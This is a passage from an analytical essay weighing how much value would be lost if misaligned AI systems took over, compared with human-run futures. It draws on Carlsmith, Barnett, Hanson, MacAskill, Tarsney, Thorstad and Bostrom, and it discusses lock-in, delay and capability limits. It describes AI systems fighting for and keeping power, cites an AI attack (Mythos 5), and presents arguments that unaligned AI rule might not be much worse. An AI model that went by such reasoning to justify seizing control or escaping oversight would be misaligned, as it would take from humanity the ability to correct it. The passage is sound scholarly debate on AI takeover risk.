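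The loss depends on multiplying the two amounts together, as well as on the AI's power. If people simply added them, the AI could spend everything on pleasure and nothing would be lost. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive. He cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are a very particular kind of small difference, because each removes one value completely. An AI with a slightly distorted idea of friendship might do much less damage than one with no idea of it.

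Fragility mainly concerns what AI systems would do after a takeover, but it could also give them more reason to attempt a difficult or risky one. If slightly different values lead to very different ideal worlds, the future that humans want would look almost worthless to the AI systems too, so they would have less to lose by fighting.

A future run by many AIs wouldn't necessarily be better than one run by a single AI. If one AI filled its share of the galaxies with paper clips while others filled theirs with staples and drawing pins, humans would have no more reason to value the result than if a single AI had filled them all with paper clips.

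### Why it might be worth more

Barnett argues for a higher *a* in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. AI systems with goals unlike ours might be conscious and enjoy achieving those goals. He considers a person's wish for a luxury watch no worthier than an AI's wish for a paper clip, and satisfying either wish could be good for whoever has it.

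A total utilitarian who opposes takeover therefore needs a reason to expect less wellbeing under AI rule. One possibility is that misaligned AI systems might be less likely to be conscious. Barnett doubts this, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by kinds of information processing that AI systems could carry out too. And because developers train aligned and misaligned systems on much the same human writing, he expects even misaligned systems to have values fairly close to ours.

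Humans might also be more likely than AI systems to create happy beings on purpose. Barnett thinks this is a weak argument, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, mainly for meat. Many people would rather preserve wild nature than replace it with data centres full of happy minds. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, work to prevent misalignment could be good, bad or roughly neutral.

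Paul Christiano is less hopeful about AI successors. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says that people who would be happy for AI systems to inherit the universe tend to think of them as children who will make their own strange art. He thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to companies, and imagines an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the universe pursuing whatever goal an AI has in place of profit. Barnett answers that even an AI with such a goal could be conscious.

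An AI can matter morally without wanting anything good for anyone else. In the long run, what AI rulers want probably matters more than whether they have feelings. A conscious AI that wanted only paper clips would turn most of a galaxy into paper clips and create no more conscious minds than its factories needed. An AI that had no feelings but wanted to create flourishing beings might leave a far better future.

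Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to think so. They argue that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost any others. Suppose someone deliberately spends 1% of all resources on creating the best possible lives, and that each unit spent this way produces 1,000 times as much value as a unit spent on ordinary production. The 1% would then produce

10 ÷ (10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.91, or 91%

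of all the value there is. The number of conscious workers in an AI economy would hardly matter by comparison. What would matter is whether anyone in power wanted to create good lives for their own sake.

Some humans already want this. Barnett may be right that some misaligned AI systems would too, since they would have learned human moral concepts. But Mythos 5's attack showed that a system can know a concept without acting on it. Until there is better evidence about what AI systems would do with power, this is a reason to expect *a* to be lower than *h*.

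### Suffering and the welfare of AI systems

AI rulers who didn't care about suffering might cause a great deal of it. They would need workers, and if pain turned out to be an efficient way to guide a worker's behaviour, they would have no reason to avoid it. MacAskill's personal estimate is that suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as a comparable amount of happiness. If a fraction *s* of all experience is suffering and it has weight *w*, the total is below zero when

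*s* > 1 ÷ (1 + *w*)

If suffering counts 4 times as much as happiness, a future would be worse than nothing once suffering made up more than 20% of its experience. If suffering counts 10 times as much, the limit would be about 9%.

A future run by humans carries the same danger. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and they think this may outweigh most or all gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. Most minds in a human-run future might be digital, and people might own them as they now own software. Even if those minds enjoyed their work, they might be far worse off than they could have been, and owning them might be wrong in itself.

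People could also make the opposite mistake. If digital minds got the vote and multiplied much faster than humans, they would soon control society. For anyone who thinks human values are special, almost everything worthwhile might then disappear without a fight.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that morally acceptable AI development must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral concern. These aims can conflict because developers keep AI systems under control by rewriting their goals, deceiving them in tests and shutting them down, any of which could wrong a being whose interests matter morally.

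Hanson thinks freeing AI systems would cost people little. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he argues that AI systems could multiply so easily that competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. Owning them would therefore bring in little more than hiring them. He worries that people, out of fear, will refuse to free them and so give them a reason to revolt.

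If AI welfare counts, it could raise or lower both *h* and *a*. A human-run future that depended on billions of mistreated digital workers might be worth less than nothing. But a takeover wouldn't necessarily help those workers, because AI rulers with no concern for others might treat them just as badly.

### Whether our descendants would share our values

Hanson's main challenge is about *h*. Carlsmith reconstructs it roughly as follows:

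1. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would lead to a nearly worthless future.
2. AI systems are not more likely to do either.
3. The extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group, which Hanson calls "othering".

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Hanson defends it by arguing that people underestimate both how much AI systems will resemble us and how much future humans will differ from us.

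He expects AI systems to resemble us because companies will design them to do jobs that humans do now. He also thinks the threat of punishment is the main thing that stops people from robbing each other, and that it could restrain AI systems too. Carlsmith thinks this part of the case needs more argument. A system can do a human job without having human values. And laws that protect people may not restrain AI systems that hold most of the military power, because no one may be able to punish them.

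Hanson's argument about future humans is stronger. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he thinks the main causes were competition, chance and new technology rather than careful reasoning. Faster technological change would make values change faster too. If they changed 50 times faster than before, a century would bring as much change as the previous 5,000 years. Our descendants would then be "unaligned" with us even if nobody ever built AGI.

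Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they had time to think them over. But he accepts for the sake of argument that future humans, left to themselves, would create a world we would find worthless even after reflection. In that case, he says, people who care about the future should want more influence over how human values change, but it doesn't follow that they should worry less about AI. They wouldn't have to impose today's opinions forever, since they could leave room for changes they would approve of on reflection.

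Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't stop values from changing. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we created beings devoted to maximising suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they had left us alone. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have persuaded him that it was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this defence of change, because he denies that reasoning caused most changes in values.

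Carlsmith's reply answers the question of what to do, but Hanson's argument could still mean that a takeover would lose much less value. Suppose the future is worth 0.5 if humans stay in charge and their values stay on course, 0.1 if they stay in charge but their values drift, and 0.05 if AIs run it. If values would drift, a takeover loses 0.05 instead of 0.45. Preventing the drift would add 0.4, but only if humans were still in charge. None of this is a reason to think that AI rulers would do well.

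### Whether fragility applies to humans too

In another essay in the series, Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's argument to humans. Several of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe in which people had the same perfect experience over and over, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. The two groups live and think in much the same way, but with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would leave it empty.

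If every small difference in values is fatal, most people should fear each other's ideal futures almost as much as an AI's. They should even distrust their own future selves, who might read a persuasive book and change their minds. Carlsmith calls this attitude "an even deeper atheism" because it means trusting no one except one's present self. He does not hold it, and neither does Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paper clips.

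Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient assumption that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. He adds that if differences between humans turn out not to be fatal, this would be a clue that some differences between humans and AI systems aren't fatal either.

So fragility alone can't easily justify both a high *h* and an *a* of zero. Humans must also be similar enough to one another to create futures the rest of us would value, while misaligned AI systems are not similar enough to us to do so. This is plausible, because humans share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, but nobody knows how much similarity is enough.

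A future run by humans might also be better because many people could share power. If people with different values divided up the future, and a tenth of it were run according to one person's values, that person could count *h* as at least about 0.1 even if the rest were worthless to them. This assumes that value grows in proportion to resources and that nobody uses their share to do harm. After an AI takeover, it might be that no part of the future is run according to that person's values.

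### How far a human-run future might fall short

Even if human values don't drift, Moorhouse and MacAskill think most human-run futures would fall far short of the best feasible one. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live happy, free lives, war has ended, animals hardly suffer and nature has recovered. Such a society could still have a serious flaw that its members never noticed, such as mistreating digital minds or banning the most valuable experiences. It might also be too small. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

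They illustrate the danger with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

whereas a future that beats 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48. The average is therefore only about 6.5% of the best. With ten factors, the average falls to 0.001.

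These results depend heavily on the assumption that each factor could fall anywhere. If people noticed their worst mistakes and kept every factor above 0.5, the average with five factors would be 0.75⁵, or about 0.24. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people in the future might not recognise their mistakes, especially if they had designed themselves or their children to be satisfied. MacAskill estimates that *h* is below 0.1.

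A takeover could still do harm if *h* is low, because the best futures would be hard for AI rulers to reach too. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of reaching the best feasible future, AI rulers have a 1% chance, and every other future is worthless. Then *h* is 0.1, *a* is 0.01, and the defeat lowers expected value by 0.09. That is nine tenths of the expected value under human control, but less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future.

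### How moral views change the answer

The comparison also depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose AI rulers would create 1,000 billion short digital lives, each with a wellbeing of 3, while humans would create 10 billion long lives, each with a wellbeing of 100. On the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of every life, the AI-run future is better, by 3,000 billion to 1,000 billion. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each life's wellbeing before adding. With a threshold of 5, each digital life counts as −2 and each human life as 95, so the human-run future is better, by 950 billion to −2,000 billion.

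Barnett considers two other moral views. On the first, only the lives of people who exist now or will exist soon matter, so a takeover's effects a billion years later wouldn't count, and Karnofsky's claim would fail. On the second, the survival of the human species matters for its own sake, so human extinction would be a terrible loss however well the AI civilisation did. Barnett rejects the second view because it favours one species over others. He adds that it might justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to make extinction one percentage point less likely, even though billions of people would die as a result.

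If the value of the future has a ceiling that one flourishing planet would nearly reach, a takeover that left humans flourishing on Earth might reduce that value very little. Suffering elsewhere could reduce it much more. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view on which good and bad are totalled separately and given equal weight. If one star system's worth of good gets halfway to the ceiling, one star system's worth of bad takes away the same amount. In a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, a single terrible star system could then cancel half of the greatest value the civilisation could have.

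Moral realists believe that some moral views are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, AI systems might discover the correct view and run the future well without any human influence, but only if the systems also cared about acting on it. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says reality "hits back" at false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. He sees nothing comparable that would correct an AI's goals.

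Anti-realists can judge the future by the values they would hold after ideal reflection. For them, *a* depends on how close the AI rulers' values are to these, and *h* on how close other people's are. Realists have less reason to assume that humans would do better, because human values might be further from the moral truth than an AI's.

Uncertainty about all this is itself a reason to keep humans in charge for now. They could study the question and later hand power to AI successors if that seemed better, whereas victorious AI systems might never hand it back. Take the earlier example, in which *h* is 0.1 and *a* has an 80% chance of being 0 and a 20% chance of being 0.6. Giving AI systems control at once is worth 0.12 on average. If humans waited, found out which was true and handed over power only in the good case, the average would be

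0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2

Humans might not find out, or might refuse to give up power even if they did. But in this example, waiting is the better choice if there is more than a 20% chance they would hand over power in the good case.

It therefore seems reasonable to expect *a* to be lower than *h*, although the arguments don't justify treating *a* as exactly zero or *h* as close to 1. MacAskill points out that anyone who calls a takeover bad for the long-run future has to make this kind of judgement. He argues that human-run futures probably differ enormously in value, even if people feel safe making the judgement because those futures seem far more like each other than like any AI-run one. If one human-run future were worth 0.4 and another 0.05, choosing between them would matter more than whether an AI-run future worth nothing replaced a human-run one worth 0.1.

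## What the long future adds to the case for acting now

If an AI-run future would be worse than a human-run one, the value of preventing a defeat depends partly on how long the difference would last. Suppose an action lowers the chance of defeat by Δ*p*, and a year of human control is worth *D* more than a year of AI control. Suppose also that the difference has a constant chance *r* of ending each year. It then lasts 1/*r* years on average, and the expected value of the action is

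Δ*p* × *D* × (1/*r*)

Suppose an action lowers the chance of defeat by one in a million, and *D* is 1. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, the difference lasts 1,000 years on average and the action is worth 0.001. If *r* is 1 in a billion, it is worth 1,000, a million times as much.

Now suppose someone doubts that anything lasts so long, and gives the lower rate only a 1% chance. The expected duration is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,990 years

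and the unlikely case supplies more than 99.99% of it. Even a one-in-a-million chance of the lower rate would supply half the total. Averaging the two rates first would hide this, because the average is about 1 in 1,010, which suggests a duration of only 1,010 years.

The sum is easy to misuse, though, because *D* has to be the average difference in the cases where lock-in happens, and those cases may be unusual. If AI rulers could hold on to power for a billion years, a human dictator probably could too. Suppose that in 55% of the cases where lock-in is possible, human control is better by 1, and in the other 45% it is worse by 1. *D* is then 0.1, and the 10 million years count for only a million. If the odds were even, they would add nothing.

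The rate *r* also has to include everything that could end the difference. Humans might regain control after a defeat, or they might avoid a defeat this century and lose to other AI systems later. If the chance of that later loss is 1 in 10,000 a year, the difference lasts about 10,000 years, however secure AI systems would have been after winning this century.

### Whether the effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything done today could have predictable effects in a million years, because they expect later events to cancel those effects, as wars, migrations and inventions undid the plans of most past rulers. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that civilisation has constantly changed, but argues that this doesn't show it will keep changing. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot. Death, unreliable successors and new inventions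 have kept societies changing, and he expects them to matter much less after AGI.

He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so this would shrink the typical error in a forecast of the future's value by only about 18%, since √(2/3) is about 0.82. He attributes most of the fall to other causes, so human extinction and AI takeover together account for less than a sixth of the original variance. That is still a huge amount if the future is long, but a great deal also depends on other events.

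MacAskill makes a good case that this century could settle something important, but it is harder to show that anyone can tell which actions would make the future better. For example, rulers who never died might learn from their mistakes or repeat them forever. This is less of a problem for work to prevent an AI takeover, because there are at least some reasons to expect AI rulers to do worse than humans.

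### Putting numbers on it

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests how quickly our influence on the future would have to fade before the far future stopped mattering. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives at $3,000 each. The other is work to prevent existential catastrophes, and he counts only its effects more than 1,000 years from now.

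He makes the second option deliberately weak. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours people would work in that time, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. The benefit lasts until some event makes the original success irrelevant, such as a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation arising where the old one would have been.

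The table gives the value of the second option when the health programme is worth 1. In the last column, people spread at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million of them.

| Chance per year that the benefit ends | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
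| 1 in a billion | 4.7 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column rises so fast because a civilisation that lasts ten times as long can also reach up to 1,000 times as many stars. The second option is better only when the yearly chance is below about 1 in 80 million if people stay on Earth, or about 1 in 7,400 if they settle other stars.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. He argues that it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement or, if settlement happens, to a yearly rate of one in a million or lower. Even at those minimums, which together amount to a one in a million chance, the second option is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Almost all of that value comes from the unlikely case, as it did with the 1% chance of lock-in.

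He nevertheless suspects that people should plan for thousands or millions of years rather than billions. If the benefit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending each year, nearly all its value comes within the next one to two million years. The argument may therefore not require a future as long as Karnofsky's "billions of years".

Tarsney's example compares having a civilisation with having none. The difference in value would probably be smaller for an AI takeover, since the AI systems would build something. The difference might also end sooner, because one group can lose power to another without anyone going extinct. Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to be easier to undo than extinction. A takeover that left humans alive would be harder to undo than those changes but easier to undo than extinction.

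### If the danger never ends

A victory this century is worth much less if humans then face the same danger in the next. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad explores this with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

which is four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

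Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Their chance of survival rises by *fr*. Survival gains them this century plus the expected future, and those add up to *v*/*r*. The value of the cut is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%, because halving a higher risk removes more of it, but a higher risk also leaves less of a future to save. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but only six months if it is 20%.

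These figures rise if we assume that future centuries will be better than this one, but not by enough to give a pessimist an astronomical result. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. In the simple model, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of the present century's value.

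Pessimists can escape this result if the danger is temporary, an idea known as the time of perils. With a 20% risk in each dangerous century, Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
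| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend but will probably live a long life after that. That person has good reason to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety soon. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people each of them acts for by at most 20. He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new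 technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, as a device for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period. That possibility matters most for Karnofsky's claim, because the case for lock-in is that AI could make those in power extremely secure. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of one in a billion per year, then by Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160,000 centuries. With only a 1% chance of such security, it is still worth about 1,600.

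Thorstad's argument therefore adds a condition to the case for preventing a takeover, but doesn't defeat it. Anyone who relies on the long future has to believe there is a real chance that humans who survive this century will become very secure. They also have to hope that this security won't come from a dictatorship as bad as the AI rule it prevented.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected-value reasoning can favour an action that will almost certainly achieve nothing. A one in 10¹⁸ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives has a higher expected value than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Philosophers call it fanaticism to choose the gamble on these grounds.

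Tarsney admits that his result is open to this charge. He suggests a rough test, which is to leave out the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability and see whether the choice changes. On his pessimistic assumptions, the advantage of the long-term option could depend on outcomes with a joint probability of about one in 10¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic ones, people might have to ignore chances as high as one in 100 million, or higher, before they preferred the health programme. There is no agreed rule for how small a chance has to be before people may ignore it, but Tarsney develops a principle for this in another paper. He concludes that it probably still requires people to put existential risk first when that has the higher expected value, but says this conclusion isn't very robust.

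The charge is weaker against humanity's efforts as a whole. If governments and companies together could lower the chance of defeat by one percentage point, and lock-in had a 1% chance of following a defeat, their efforts would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing a billion-year outcome. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. Each donor's share of the effect would be tiny, but so is each voter's chance of deciding an election, and few people conclude that elections don't matter. If the chance of lock-in were one in a trillion, the charge would apply to those joint efforts too, and basing policy on the calculation would be unwise.

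The calculation also assumes that possible future people count as much as people alive now. Giving them less weight changes little, since even at a thousandth of the weight, 10 million years would still count as 10,000. But if only people who exist now or will exist soon matter, most of the billion years no longer count.

Someone who can't decide between moral views might average over them, as people do with uncertain facts. Tarsney points out that even a very small credence in total utilitarianism would then be enough to decide the result, because so much is at stake on that view. This looks like fanaticism again, applied to morality, and philosophers disagree about whether to average over moral views. An alternative is to give each view a share of influence, like parties in a parliament, so that no view wins just because its stakes are higher.

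### What remains without the long future

Even if lock-in were impossible, Karnofsky would want people to give far more attention to the handover from humans to something very different. He considers his thin treatment of lock-in a smaller weakness than doubts about whether AI would change the world quickly, or much at all.

The lives of people alive today may be enough to justify work on AI safety. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, or about 4 billion. If health programmes can save 333 lives for $1 million, the same money spent on AI safety would need to lower the chance of defeat by about one in 12 million to save as many on average. This comparison leaves out future generations and what survivors would lose by living under AI rule.

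Nobody knows whether the money could achieve that much. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is one in 10 million for each $1 million. If the same figure held for AI takeover, the money would save about 400 lives on average, slightly more than the health programme. With Tarsney's own deliberately low figure, it would save less than a ten-thousandth of a life.

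So the long future matters most to this choice if the work is expensive or unlikely to succeed. Thorstad notes that doubts about the argument for AI takeover make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive by comparison. Even a modest fall in the estimated benefit of AI safety work could change the choice of someone who counts only present lives, while someone who also counts lives over a possible billion years might still choose it after the estimate fell a thousandfold.

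### When to wait

The two outlooks differ more sharply on delay. One year is a billionth of a billion-year future. If AI systems put that whole future at risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion. If an AI-run future would be 90% as good as a human-run one, that threshold rises to only about one in 100 million.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes the general point that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. This holds from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which summarises that point in a footnote, considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them, so Bostrom compares building it to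 risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because everyone would then have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumed remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years with superintelligence. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

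That model allows only a choice between now and never. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and pointless for people who will die in the meantime if it is very slow. In the basic model, caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, because the extra centuries of life count for less.

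As a simplified example, suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise end ageing. About 62 million people, or 0.8% of everyone alive, die each year. A one-year delay would leave people alive now with the same overall chance of survival if it lowered the risk from 20% to about 19.4%, and a ten-year delay would do so if it lowered the risk to about 13.5%. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk only to 19% would therefore be bad for them, but someone who cares mainly about the next billion years would strongly favour it.

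But the price of one billionth per year is too low, because other catastrophes could happen during the wait. Ord's estimate of natural risks, about one in a million a year, would raise the price a thousandfold if superintelligence would have removed those risks. Suppose war and engineered diseases bring the total to 0.1% a year. Humanity then has about a 99% chance of surviving the ten-year delay, followed by an 81% chance of surviving the launch:

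0.99 × 0.81 ≈ 0.802

Launching at once gives it 0.8, so the delay is now barely worth it, even on the long view.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the push to accelerate AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly supporting it. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so appealing to the interests of existing people doesn't persuade all of them. In a note posted with the paper, Bostrom stresses that it leaves out other important factors and that he put off the impersonal analysis for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the reply to critics was that concern for existing people could be one voice in a "moral parliament", not the whole answer.

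The people who decide when to launch AI may also have their own reasons to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. Making AI somewhat safer could therefore lead such people to launch it sooner, which might offset some of the benefit.

### Keeping decisions reversible

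People can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but they might never recover from a defeat. Waiting isn't fully reversible either, because the people who died during the pause would not get their lives back. Still, if nobody yet knows which future is better, keeping the choice open has value.

Fast progress makes careful decisions harder. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to force many such decisions in quick succession, and argue that people can't leave all of them to future AI systems, because some will come before trustworthy systems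 exist.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, lists ways to delay irreversible choices. One is to slow the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Governments could require safety tests for AI systems used in AI research, keep humans involved in decisions, or limit how many chips and power stations anyone builds in a year. But if one country slows down, another can overtake it. MacAskill thinks cooperation may still be possible, because leaders who already hold power have little to gain from a sudden upheaval, and each country would probably notice if the other sped up. A country with a large lead could also slow down safely, but that lead might let it dominate everyone else.

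MacAskill also proposes that new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. In the 1960s, countries set up Intelsat, a shared satellite network, under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks the same approach would suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may use resources in space. He warns that he hasn't examined his proposals closely and that some could do more harm than good.

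An expiry date would also help with one danger of slowing AI down. An organisation strong enough to stop every company and country from building advanced AI might use that strength to stay in power, which could take away the options the limit was meant to protect. But if limits expire automatically, a few countries could end one when it is most needed by refusing to renew it.

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability. Measured against the long future, a limit that is too strict for a few years would sacrifice very little, while one that is too loose could lose nearly everything, so it makes sense to start strict and relax the limit as evidence of safety accumulates. Most of the loss from a strict limit would fall on people who are old or ill now. For existing people, Bostrom instead prefers reaching AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before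 deploying it fully. That would shorten the wait for new medicines and let researchers test the actual system, but only if they could keep it under control during the pause. A capability limit doesn't depend on such control, because it would take effect before anyone had built the system.
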